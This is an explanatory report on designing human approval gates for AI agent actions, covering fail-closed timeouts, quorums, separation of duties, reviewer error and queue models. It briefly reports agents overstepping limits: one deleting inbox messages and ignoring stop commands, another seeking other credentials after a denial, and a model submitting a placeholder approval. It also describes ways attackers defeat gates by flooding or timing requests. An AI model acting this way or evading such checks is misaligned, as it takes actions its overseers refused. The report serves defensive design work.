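# Default denial, quorums and separation of duties in human approval of AI decisions

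## Approval requests, reviewers and the two kinds of error

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and using other software. It can send email, spend money, change permissions and delete files. Organisations that use agents often require a person to approve any action with serious consequences before the agent takes it. How much protection this gives depends heavily on what the system is designed to do when nobody answers, and on how many people must approve and who they are.

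Suppose a company has moved its customer orders to a new system, and a developer tells an agent to clean up after the move. The agent proposes to delete the old production database. The deletion is right if the database now does nothing except cost money, but disastrous if a forgotten service still writes new orders to it, and the command looks the same in both cases.

An approval gate is the point at which the software holds that command until someone decides. The requester is the developer, for whom the agent proposes the action. A reviewer is anyone whose decision the gate accepts, and in some products that is a second AI system. The gate has to be outside the agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". Nothing enforced that instruction, and the agent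 began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes one way to build an enforced gate. The workflow issues a token and pauses while an approval application shows the request to a reviewer. The workflow resumes only when the application returns the token with a yes or a no. Most actions should never reach a reviewer. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a version in which fixed rules block the most dangerous actions and allow the low-risk ones, and a person sees only the rest.

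If the request to delete the database reaches a reviewer, they may approve it, refuse it or not respond. Gates commonly have a timeout, a period after which the software settles an unanswered request without a reviewer's decision. A fail-closed gate blocks the deletion whenever a valid approval is missing, for whatever reason. If the gate is fail-open, the deletion goes ahead when nobody responds. Before the timeout expires, the system can also try escalation, passing the request to another reviewer.

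The company may want more than one opinion, in which case it can require a quorum, meaning that at least *k* of *n* eligible reviewers must approve. Under a 2-of-3 rule, two of the three database administrators have to say yes. Separation of duties means that whoever proposes an action may not also approve it. Here that excludes both the agent and the developer who set it to work. It is easy to have either rule without the other. If a quorum of two counts the developer's own yes, the company gets only one outside opinion, the same as with a single approver under separation of duties.

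### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

An approval gate can produce two kinds of error. Wrongful approval means approving an action that the reviewer should have refused. Wrongful refusal means refusing an action that the reviewer should have approved, or letting the request expire.

| At the gate | A service still uses the database | The database is really obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approves | Wrongful approval | Right outcome |
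| Reviewer refuses | Right outcome | Wrongful refusal |
| Nobody answers, fail-closed | Right outcome, by default | Wrongful refusal |
| Nobody answers, fail-open | Same damage as a wrongful approval | Right outcome, by default |

Changing the rule moves cases between the columns of mistakes. Hold the reviewers' answers constant and require one more yes: some approvals become refusals, and no refusal becomes an approval. Wrongful approvals can then only fall or stay level, and wrongful refusals can only rise or stay level. Switching from fail-open to fail-closed has the same effect on every request that nobody answers. At the extreme, a gate that refuses everything never makes a wrongful approval, and it is useless. (Reviewers may not in fact answer the same way once they know that someone else is checking, which is a matter for experiment.)

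Reviewers can reduce both errors together only by getting better at telling good requests from bad ones, and even reviewers who improve at this tend to reject more good requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge 960 requests from an agent, half of them harmful, using four different screens. The volunteers approved 55.0% of the harmful requests with a conventional prompt and 24.2% with the most informative screen. Their approvals of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%, though that is a difference of only seven requests out of 120 and could be chance.

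In practice, far fewer than half of requests are harmful. If one in a hundred were, the better screen would prevent about 31 wrongful approvals per 10,000 requests and add roughly 580 wrongful refusals, or about 19 for each harmful action stopped. That tradeoff is well worth making to protect a production database, but not a scratch file that anyone can regenerate. Wrongly refusing a request can also do more harm than approving it. If the agent had asked to lock an account that a thief was using, letting the request expire would have left the thief with access.

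The balance between the two kinds of error can also shift when reviewers have no new information. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 people emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports and asked whether each was right. Some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This extra work made them accept more wrong figures and reject fewer right ones, while overall accuracy hardly changed (68% against 66%). An approval screen that requires one click to approve but a written explanation to refuse probably shifts errors in the same direction.

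### Why one reviewer is a weak check

In Yan's study, 34 participants without software backgrounds had to allow or deny every action an assistant took over a simulated day. They allowed 94.1% of the actions the day's tasks required and blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond those tasks. This suggests that a lone reviewer prevents some harm but misses a good deal of it. Twelve of the 34, for example, approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet that no task called for.

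Part of the reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows bad advice from the machine, as when a reviewer approves the deletion because the agent proposed it. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a reviewer approves the deletion because no warning appeared.

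The clearest measurements come from medicine. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. An eye-tracking study in the same review measured errors of omission. On cancers that the AI had failed to flag, ten breast-screening readers had a median sensitivity of 71% working alone and 39% with the AI's prompts. Neither result gives a rate for ordinary practice. Twelve of Dratsch's 40 test suggestions were wrong, far more than a system in clinical use would produce, and no patient depended on the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the size of the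 bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

The tendency to defer may not be limited to advice from machines. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Adding a reviewer may therefore not fix the problem, because the second person may defer to the first.

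A more mundane problem is that people who see too many requests stop reading them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, uses the common term "approval fatigue" for this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use such agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said that they read requests carefully, 20.6% that they approve by default, and 33.6% that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". However, 76.6% of respondents said that they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so our database deletion might be read more carefully than most requests.

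Human reviewers may not catch a dangerous request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts of a coding session. They refused it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. These figures call for some caution, because the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, and because Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check. Anthropic also does not report how often the testers or the automated check wrongly refused harmless commands in that test, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The paper also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weak evidence of careless review because most prompts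 are harmless.

Even an attentive reviewer can judge only what is on the screen. Hossain and colleagues open with an example in which a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. The agent builds a file from the raw invoice rows and then asks to send it. The recipient is on the approved list and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the final request looks wrong. Adding the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps reduced wrongful approvals to 32.5%. Most of the total improvement came from supplying these facts, and the rest came from arranging them better. The extra reading raised the median decision time from 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt to 38.6 with the log and 33.2 with the best screen. That is a large demand on a reviewer who is already clicking every ten seconds.

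Sometimes a reviewer has the facts but lacks the knowledge to use them. Beck's participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures but only 31% of errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules to detect. Missing facts and missing knowledge both matter for quorums because they produce correlated errors, meaning that reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same cases. For example, three administrators who see the same uninformative command may all approve it.

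Last, the reviewer may want to approve the request. The person who approves a coding agent's action very often gave it the task and is waiting for the result. An employee whose manager counts cases closed per hour has a similar motive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as real only if overriding the machine does not hurt the reviewer's career under such a measure. Self-interest is a plausible cause of wrongful approval, but the experiments above provide almost no evidence of how large its effect is, because the volunteers and testers gained nothing from the actions they approved.

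### Where the rules come from

Both design choices are much older than AI agents. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles for computer protection. One, which they credited to E. Glaser in 1965, was "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a system should start from no access and grant it only when someone has justified it. They argued that a fault in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse a legitimate user, who complains, while a fault in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let the wrong person in, which may go unnoticed. They were writing about access to stored information, and the fail-closed timeout extends their reasoning to unanswered requests.

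Another principle, credited to R. Needham in 1973, was "separation of privilege". A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples included bank deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons. The quorum developed from this principle. They thought all eight of the principles worked best as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that broke one deserved a careful second look.

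Separation of duties owes much to bookkeeping. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson argued that military computer security aimed mainly to keep secrets, while businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error in their records. To prevent these, businesses divided each operation among different people. An employee who orders goods, records their arrival and authorises the payment can pay for goods that never came. If different people handle these steps, the fraud needs an accomplice, but the rule offers no protection once employees collude.

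Separation of duties can apply to the person or to the item. A strict firm might bar clerks who prepare payment vouchers from ever issuing checks. A looser one lets a clerk do both jobs, but not for the same voucher. Approval gates mostly follow the looser form. For example, a developer may approve a colleague's deletion but not one proposed by their own agent.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

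Calculation shows what follows from assumptions. For example, it can show how much a second approver would reduce wrongful approvals if the two people erred independently, but it can't show whether their errors are in fact independent.

Experiments provide the best evidence about causes, because the researchers know which requests were harmful and can count both kinds of error. But they are unrealistic, since harmful requests are far more common than in real work and the consequences are imaginary. It is unclear which way this distorts the results, because in real work the rarity of harmful requests may make reviewers less attentive, while real consequences may make them more so.

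Field studies observe people doing their actual jobs, usually without a reliable record of which approvals were mistakes. The groups they compare may also differ from the start. For example, among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users opted into the automated check at the time, so the two groups may have been different users doing different work. Surveys have the further problem that most people dislike admitting they approve things without reading them.

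Documentation, or better still a test of the software, can show that a particular version of a product denies a request after a timeout, but not that users are safer as a result. The next release may also behave differently. Vendors' guidance is even weaker evidence. AWS's advice on approval gates, for example, is a recommendation rather than a finding, a distinction Sánchez makes when grading medical evidence.

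Incident reports prove that a failure can happen and often show how. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, as when a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains. These figures don't measure how often review fails, because nobody counted the requests that went well. Reports also overrepresent wrongful approvals, because a deleted database is more likely to be reported than a cleanup job that waited all weekend for an answer.

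Laws set out what an organisation must do, and sometimes who must do it. European data-protection law and the EU's AI Act both rely on human oversight, but a company can comply on paper by naming a reviewer. Whether that person has the time, knowledge and freedom to say no depends on the workplace and cannot be determined from the law.

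## Why and how an unanswered request becomes a refusal

If the request to delete the old database goes to an administrator who has just left for the day, a fail-closed gate has to treat the lack of a reply as a refusal. It must do so without running the command, losing the request or leaving the developer to guess what happened.

### From request to refusal

At 17:00 the agent proposes the deletion, and the gate stores the exact command without running it. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes this step in a business system with 85 tools. The software saves a snapshot of the request's parameters and waits for approval. The published procedure sets no deadline for this step ("Suspend; await approval"), so on its own it could leave the deletion pending indefinitely.

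An agent can continue unrelated work while it waits for an answer. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) sets out an open specification for software that checks an agent's actions before they run. When the software pauses an action because it has too little information to judge it, the specification requires it to pause any later action that depends on the result, and recommends letting unrelated actions through. The same rule makes sense while a person is deciding. The agent shouldn't switch off the old database's backups yet, but it can keep updating the documentation.

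The gate then notifies a reviewer. Errico requires that the reviewer have access to the full context of the action, and Pan and Hou add a preview of what the action would change. For our database, the most useful line in a preview would be the time of the last write, because a database that something wrote to 40 seconds ago isn't obsolete.

If nobody has answered by 17:10, the gate sends a reminder, and at 17:15 it escalates to the administrator on call. Published specifications give little guidance on this step. Errico requires the software to send requests to approvers whom the organisation has named, but leaves the delegation of approvals to future research. Fatmi (2026) deliberately leaves escalation out of *Faramesh*, a design for a similar layer of control software. Whatever the schedule, the second person needs enough time to read the request, so escalating at 17:29 would be too late.

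At 17:30 the request expires, and the gate refuses it and notifies the agent. The wording of that notice matters because nobody has judged the deletion to be wrong. An agent that receives only "denied" may abandon a sound task, while one that receives "try again" may resubmit the request every few minutes all night. Errico describes a worse case, in which an agent responds to a denial by looking for other credentials instead of reporting the problem to the user. A better message would state that nobody answered and instruct the agent not to attempt the deletion another way, but to inform the developer, who can ask again in the morning.

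Last, the gate records the outcome. Errico requires a signed receipt for every action, and a follow-up receipt when a paused action times out or gets a decision. The log should list expired requests separately from those a reviewer refused. Otherwise the company can't tell how many requests go unanswered, or check later how many of those were harmful. It needs both figures to judge its timeout rule.

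### Late, altered and stale approvals

At 17:31 the administrator sees the request on their phone and taps "approve". The gate has already refused the request, so the tap must not run the command. An approval that arrives at almost the same instant as the expiry is harder to handle, because one part of the software might act on the approval and another on the refusal. Fatmi's design prevents this by moving each request from pending to final in one indivisible step. Whichever event comes first determines the outcome, and every process waiting on the request gets the same answer. The screen can then show the administrator that the approval came too late, with an option to open a new request.

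An approval should cover only the action that the reviewer saw. Otherwise the agent could get approval to delete "orders_old" and use it to delete "orders". Errico cites security research showing that attackers can forge approval prompts, or show the user one action while the software runs another. In Fatmi's design, the software rewrites every proposed action in a standard form that covers who is acting, on what, and with which parameters. It then computes a hash of that form, a short fingerprint that changes if any of those details change. The permit includes this hash, and the component that runs the command rejects any permit whose hash doesn't match the action. In Fatmi's tests, all 10,000 attempts to reuse an old permit for a new action failed. This protects against a swap after approval, but it doesn't help if the reviewer's screen described the action badly.

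Even a matching permit can become outdated before the agent uses it. For example, the administrator might approve the deletion at 17:20, but the agent might not carry it out until 21:00, after a nightly billing job has started writing to the database. Fatmi's permits can carry an expiry time, after which the software must evaluate the action again, and an operator can revoke an unused permit. However, the new evaluation detects only changes that the software measures, so it will miss the billing job if the time of the last write isn't one of its inputs.

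Pending requests can also pile up, since agents may make hundreds of tool calls a minute. Errico requires a limit on how many actions the software can pause at once within a session, and beyond that limit it must refuse new ones outright. A gate that waits for people needs a similar limit. However, a faulty agent that reaches the limit with trivial requests also blocks its own sound ones. Setting the limit separately for each session keeps one agent from using up another's allowance, though they still compete for the same reviewers.

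### Three specifications compared

The two designs above treat unanswered requests differently, and a third lets the organisation choose how to treat them. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a central policy engine that answers every request from a company's agents with "allow", "deny" or "approve", where "approve" means a person must decide.

| | Errico's AARM | Fatmi's Faramesh | Raghav and colleagues' UPA |
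|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers an approval request | Refusal recommended | Refusal | Refusal or continued hold, as the organisation chooses |
| A reviewer approves | Action goes ahead | Software evaluates the action again, with the approval as one input | Action goes ahead |
| The software has no rule, or too little information | Pause, with refusal as the required default on timeout | Refusal or pause | Refusal if no rule matches |

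In AARM, Errico only recommends refusal on timeout for an action awaiting a person's approval. When the software has paused an action because it lacks information, Errico makes refusal on timeout the mandatory default and forbids fail-open behaviour. It is hard to see why a person's silence should get the weaker rule. Another clause requires the action to wait until an approval decision arrives. Read literally, that rules out approval by silence and leaves only refusing, holding or escalating, but a vendor could argue that the timeout is itself the decision. Buyers of a product that conforms to AARM should therefore test what it does when a reviewer fails to answer.

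When a reviewer approves a request in Faramesh, the software adds the approval to its information about the system and applies all its rules again before deciding whether to allow the action. If the company froze changes to its databases at 17:15 and the administrator approved the deletion at 17:20, the gate would still refuse. The other two designs don't guard against such changes, but Faramesh's second check sometimes overrules a reviewer, who may not know why.

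Fatmi also tested a prototype on a single workstation. The gate refused or paused the action in all 200 forced timeouts and emergency stops. In the same tests, about 7 in 10,000 execution attempts went through without a valid permit in normal operation. Fatmi attributes these to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced. That may be right, but the paper presents the gate as impossible to bypass, so it should explain the figure more fully.

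With UPA, the organisation decides whether an unanswered request ends or stays on hold. In either case, the database is not deleted. Ending the request makes sense for the deletion, because the developer can easily ask again and the new request will show current information. A hold makes more sense for a request such as a large payment whose paperwork took hours to prepare. But a hold needs its own deadline, or the requester can't tell whether to keep waiting.

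### An approval that nobody gave

A gate can also approve by accident. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) used three AI models to review 300 invented company projects. At each stage, a model read the project's files and submitted one of five decisions, from GO to NO_GO, within 20 turns and 40 tool calls. In one review, the software forced DeepSeek v4.1 Flash to finalise its answer, and the model submitted a placeholder GO. The project had overlapping network addresses, so the rules required NO_GO.

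This was DeepSeek's only false approval in 1,700 reviews, and the reviewer was a model under a forced deadline, not an absent person. We therefore can't infer from this case how often human approval fails in this way. But the mechanism is ordinary. A form requires a value in its decision field, a filler value ends up there, and the next program treats it as a decision. A screen for human reviewers with "approve" already selected could fail in the same way.

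Canale concludes that a timeout, an exhausted budget, an unavailable source or a malformed record must each lead to a failure state the designers have specified. For a fail-closed gate, that means the decision field should start as "no decision", and the code should run the action only after an explicit approval.

### When approval on timeout would be cheaper

Refusing by default isn't always the cheaper policy. Take one class of action, and let *p* be the share of unanswered requests that are harmful, *L* the loss when a harmful action goes ahead, and *B* the cost of blocking a sound one. If the gate approves every unanswered request, the harmful ones do their damage and the average cost per request is *pL*. If it refuses them all, the sound ones go undone and the average cost is (1 − *p*)*B*. Approving on timeout is therefore cheaper only when

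*pL* < (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as *p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

Suppose that 1% of unanswered requests are harmful, that blocking a harmless one costs $200 in delay, and that approving a harmful one costs $50,000. Approving on timeout then costs an average of $500 per unanswered request and refusing costs $198, so the gate should refuse. If a harmful action costs only $5,000, approving costs an average of $50 and refusing still costs $198, so the gate should approve. The two policies cost the same when a harmful action costs $19,800.

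An unanswered request to delete data should usually be refused, because the developer can repeat the request the next day but may not be able to restore a deleted database. A company should also be wary of relying on averages when a single loss could ruin it.

The hardest number to obtain is *p*, the share of unanswered requests that are harmful. With a loss of $50,000, approval on timeout pays only if *p* is below about 0.4%. To be 95% confident of that, the company would need to review about 750 randomly chosen expired requests and find none harmful. With a loss of $5,000, the threshold is 3.8%, and a random sample of 77 with none harmful would be enough. So a company with little data has a good reason to refuse by default when the possible loss is large, even if it suspects that nearly all its requests are fine.

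### Who controls the silence

*p* is fixed in the calculation, but a fail-open gate gives an attacker a reason to raise it. The attacker can get a request approved without fooling the reviewer, by keeping them busy or sending it at three in the morning. Fatmi lists flooding the authorisation system among attackers' aims.

If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful and reviewers miss 5% of requests regardless of content, 5 harmful and 495 sound requests go unanswered, and *p* is 1%. If an attacker times the harmful requests so that half of them go unanswered, there are 50 harmful and 495 sound requests without an answer, and *p* rises to about 9%. With the smaller loss of $5,000, approving on timeout then costs $459 per unanswered request, compared with $182 for refusing. The better policy changes from approving to refusing, although the overall share of harmful requests stays the same.

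Agents can produce a flood of requests without any attacker. In Canale's tests, the models could ask for permission to approve a project with conditions. Gemini 3.8 Flash made 864 such calls, and the software rejected 466 of them. If all 864 had gone to a person, more than half of the interruptions would have been pointless.

Merging duplicate requests helps a little. In Fatmi's design, fifty simultaneous copies of the same deletion can all wait on a single approval, but requests to delete fifty different files still need fifty decisions. A flood of requests can still do harm when the gate fails closed, because sound requests expire while the reviewer works through the junk. But the attacker only delays work instead of getting files deleted, and people tend to notice and complain when their work stops, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued about access controls in general.

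### How quickly one reviewer falls behind

Many requests will expire only because the reviewer is busy. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of systems with many agents. A simple queue model shows how early reviewers can become overloaded.

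Assume one reviewer who takes five minutes per request on average, and so can decide 12 an hour. Requests arrive at random and the reviewer takes them in order. Review times also vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). Expired requests stay in the queue, and the reviewer works through them like any others. If *λ* requests arrive each hour and the reviewer can decide *μ*, the chance that a request takes longer than *t* hours from arrival to decision is

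*e*^(−(*μ* − *λ*)*t*).

When ten requests arrive each hour, the reviewer could handle two more, and the chance that a request takes more than half an hour is *e*⁻¹, or about 37%. When six arrive, the chance is *e*⁻³, or about 5%. The busier reviewer is idle for a sixth of the time but still misses more than a third of the deadlines, because requests sometimes arrive in bunches and the reviewer can't use earlier idle time to handle them.

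| Arrivals per hour | Reviewers | Deadline | Requests that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 30 minutes | 37% |
| 8 | 1 | 30 minutes | 14% |
| 6 | 1 | 30 minutes | 5% |
| 10 | 2, sharing one queue | 30 minutes | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 90 minutes | 5% |

These figures are probably optimistic for many workplaces, because agents tend to send requests in bursts and people take breaks. Reviewers may also hurry when they see a long queue, which would reduce expired requests but risk more careless approvals.

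The obvious remedy is to send fewer actions for approval. Pan and Hou's software gives each tool a starting risk level, then raises it if the action affects more than ten items, overwrites published content or can't be undone, and lowers it if the action affects a single item. Only requests above a threshold need approval. A system can also reject some actions automatically, without review. Errico's example of a forbidden action is dropping a production database. Under such a rule, our deletion would never reach a reviewer unless the company had first reclassified the old database.

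However, removing easy requests saves less time than it seems to. Canale calculates that if a fifth of cases go to people, and those cases take twice the average time, people still do 40% of the original work. Similarly, suppose the company in our example stops requiring approval for the four easiest of every ten requests, which took two minutes each. The remaining six average seven minutes, and about 28% of them miss the half-hour deadline, compared with 5% in the table. The company also loses whatever protection it had on the four it no longer checks.

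Adding a reviewer works much better. Two people sharing one queue miss about 0.5% of deadlines, and two people with separate lists miss 3%. With one reviewer and ten arrivals an hour, 3.7 requests expire every hour. At $198 each under the cost rule, the blocked work costs about $730 an hour. A second reviewer sharing the queue cuts that to about $10, which would justify almost any salary if the $200 estimate is roughly right. The company gets none of this benefit if the second person instead double-checks every request. The first reviewer still faces all ten requests an hour and misses 37% of the deadlines, and waiting for a second answer can only raise that share.

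Extending the deadline to 90 minutes also brings expiries down to 5%, with no extra staff. But the agent waits longer and approvals have more time to go stale. A longer deadline can still run out overnight, so it should count only the hours when someone is on duty. If requests keep arriving at more than 12 an hour, the backlog grows without limit and no fixed deadline will be long enough.

If requests arrive faster than the reviewer can decide them, it helps to remove expired requests from the queue. When 20 requests arrive an hour and the expired ones stay in the queue, the reviewer eventually spends all their time on requests that the gate has already refused. If the software removes them, the reviewer can still decide up to 12 of the 20 in time.

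### When refusal does the harm

The strongest objection to refusing by default is that doing nothing can hurt people. A hospital's AI system proposes moving a patient's scan forward to tonight. A benefits agency's system proposes an emergency payment. A security agent proposes disconnecting a computer that an attacker is using. If these requests expire, the patient waits, the claimant goes without money and the attacker carries on. The people who bear the cost are rarely the ones who chose the timeout. (A weapon that loses contact with its operator raises a similar problem.)

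The cost rule supports the objection to blanket refusal in such cases. Suppose that wrongly locking a customer's account costs $50 in inconvenience, and that failing to lock one lets a thief take $5,000. Then *B* / (*B* + *L*) is about 99%, so the lock should go ahead on timeout unless more than 99 in 100 such requests are mistaken.

One reply is to choose the safe state separately for each action. Raghav and colleagues give the example of an agent that monitors a liquefied natural gas terminal. The agent may stop a transfer immediately when it detects a leak, but it needs a control-room supervisor's approval to restart it, so the transfer stays stopped if the supervisor doesn't answer.

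The example also shows how easily a designer can get this wrong. The agent may stop the transfer only if the system has validated the sensor. Because UPA refuses anything that no rule permits, the gas would keep flowing if validation failed, unless the operator had written another rule. The agent couldn't warn anyone either, because raising the alarm and notifying the control room require the same validation. An unnecessary stop would probably interrupt business for some hours, while a missed leak could kill people, so an unconfirmed reading should be enough to stop the transfer. The alarm shouldn't depend on validation.

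A designer can sometimes make refusal by default safer by changing which action needs approval. A benefits system that needs approval to continue a payment will cut the claimant off if nobody responds, so the designer can require approval to stop the payment instead. The agency will then overpay some people while it waits for an answer, but it can try to recover that money later, and it can't as easily undo an eviction caused by a missed payment.

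The agent could also take a reversible step while it waits. In Raghav and colleagues' banking example, an agent may place a temporary hold on a transaction with a high risk of fraud, but only a fraud officer can approve rejecting the transaction or blocking the account. In our database example, the agent could take the database offline for a week instead of deleting it. If a forgotten service still needed the database, it would fail visibly, and an administrator could switch the database back on. Interim steps can still do harm, since the bank's customer may miss a rent payment and the service may lose a few orders. They also need deadlines, because a hold with no end date becomes permanent without anyone's approval if the fraud officer never answers.

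Some decisions have neither a safe default nor a reversible version. A doctor may have to choose between operating tonight and waiting, when either could be fatal. The only good option then is to have a person decide, which means paying someone to be on call. Urgent requests also have to skip the ordinary queue. If ten requests arrive each hour, one in ten is urgent, and the reviewer drops everything else to deal with urgent ones, about 0.4% of urgent requests take more than half an hour. The organisation should decide what counts as urgent, because an agent that labels its own requests could label them all urgent, and 37% would again take more than half an hour.

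## How much a second approver reduces error

A second approver who checks every request doesn't shorten the queue, so the argument for adding one is that fewer mistakes will get through. The size of the reduction depends on how many reviewers must agree and whether they tend to err on the same requests.

We assume that each reviewer approves 20% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of sound ones. The corresponding figures in Yan's study were about 40% and 6%, so 20% may be too low.

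If *n* reviewers decide independently and each approves with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* of them approve is

Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), added up from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* reviewers out of *n*. For a harmful request *p* is 0.2, and for a sound one it is 0.95.

Under a 2-of-2 rule, both reviewers approve a harmful request 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. They both approve a sound one 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so the rule wrongly blocks 9.75% of sound requests. Under a 2-of-3 rule, exactly two reviewers approve a harmful request 9.6% of the time and all three do so 0.8% of the time, so 10.4% of harmful requests pass. The rule blocks a sound request only if at least two reviewers reject it, which happens about 0.7% of the time.

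| Rule | Harmful requests approved | Sound requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 5% |
| 1-of-2 | 36% | 0.25% |
| 2-of-2 | 4% | 9.75% |
| 2-of-3 | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| 3-of-4 | 2.7% | 1.4% |

Whether a second approval is worthwhile depends on the stakes. If one request in a hundred is harmful, moving from one reviewer to 2-of-2 approval prevents 16 wrongful approvals per 10,000 requests and adds about 470 wrongful refusals. If each wrongful refusal costs $200, the company pays about $5,900 for every harmful action it stops. Including $5 per request for the second reviewer's time raises that to $9,000. The second approval is therefore worthwhile if a harmful action would cost the company $50,000, but not if it would cost $5,000.

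### Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, used the same formula to study how organisations choose projects. In their committee, every member evaluates every project and at least *k* must approve. In a hierarchy, each level sees only what the level below has approved, and every level must approve. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, and the next person sees only what the last one rejected. A two-level hierarchy therefore makes the same errors as a 2-of-2 committee, and a two-person polyarchy makes the same errors as a 1-of-2 committee. The structures differ in how much work and time they take.

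For an approval gate, the hierarchy saves very little work. The first administrator passes on 95% of sound requests, and nearly all requests are sound, so the second still sees 94% of the total. The reviews also happen one after the other, which is a problem with a half-hour timeout. Working in stages saves a 2-of-3 committee much more. If the third administrator reviews only the requests on which the first two disagree, about one in ten, the average request takes 2.1 reviews instead of three. The 2-of-3 rule then justifies the cost of its extra reviews even when a harmful action costs only $5,000, since it reduces both kinds of error compared with a single reviewer.

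Sah and Stiglitz also found that a committee should require more approvals when bad projects are more common or cost more. With three administrators and a loss of $50,000 from each bad project approved, errors cost an average of $32 per request under 3-of-3 and $53 under 2-of-3. If the loss is $5,000, the averages are $29 under 3-of-3 and $7 under 2-of-3. The two rules cost the same when the loss is about $28,000.

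They also found that adding reviewers without raising *k* makes approval easier. If any two of ten administrators can approve a deletion and all ten review it, a harmful request gets through 62% of the time. A company that adds approvers to avoid delays may be weakening the check without noticing.

In an earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), Sah and Stiglitz considered the conditions that favour polyarchies more plausible than those that favour hierarchies. They were comparing ways to run an economy, and their conclusion doesn't apply to deleting databases, where 1-of-2 approval is worse than a single reviewer. It does suit the stolen customer account, where wrongly refusing to lock the account does far more harm than wrongly locking it, so anyone's approval should be enough.

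The model assumes that reviewers are equally able, want the same thing, have fixed error rates and communicate only a yes or a no. The last assumption describes the software better than the reviewers, who can also give reasons. Suppose two administrators approve the deletion and the third refuses, adding that something wrote to the database 40 seconds ago. A 2-of-3 rule that only counts votes would allow the deletion. It would be better if a refusal that cited new evidence paused the request until the other two had read that evidence.

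### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The figures so far also assume that reviewers err independently. Suppose instead that in 30% of cases the second reviewer's verdict repeats the first. A 2-of-2 rule then approves 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 4% = 8.8% of harmful requests, over twice the 4% for independent reviewers. Wrongful refusals fall a little, from 9.75% to 8.3%, because the second reviewer less often refuses a legitimate request that the first approved.

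Requiring more approvals doesn't eliminate shared errors. If all the reviewers make the same decision in 30% of cases, 3-of-3 still approves 6.6% of harmful requests, and no number of further approvals brings the figure below 6%. Wrongful refusals also keep rising, to 30% when ten people must agree. Sah and Stiglitz pointed out that a large enough committee can make perfect decisions if the required share of approvals, *k*/*n*, is set between the rates at which a reviewer approves harmful and sound requests, here 20% and 95%. But this works only if reviewers err independently. With the shared errors above, even an enormous committee would wrongly approve 6% of harmful requests and wrongly refuse 1.5% of sound ones.

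Reviewers who never confer can still make the same errors, because some requests are harder to judge than others. Suppose a quarter of harmful requests look routine, and each reviewer approves 65% of those but only 5% of the rest. Each reviewer then approves 20% of harmful requests overall. If their errors were independent, both would approve 4% of harmful requests. Instead, both approve 10.75%, and nearly all of these look routine.

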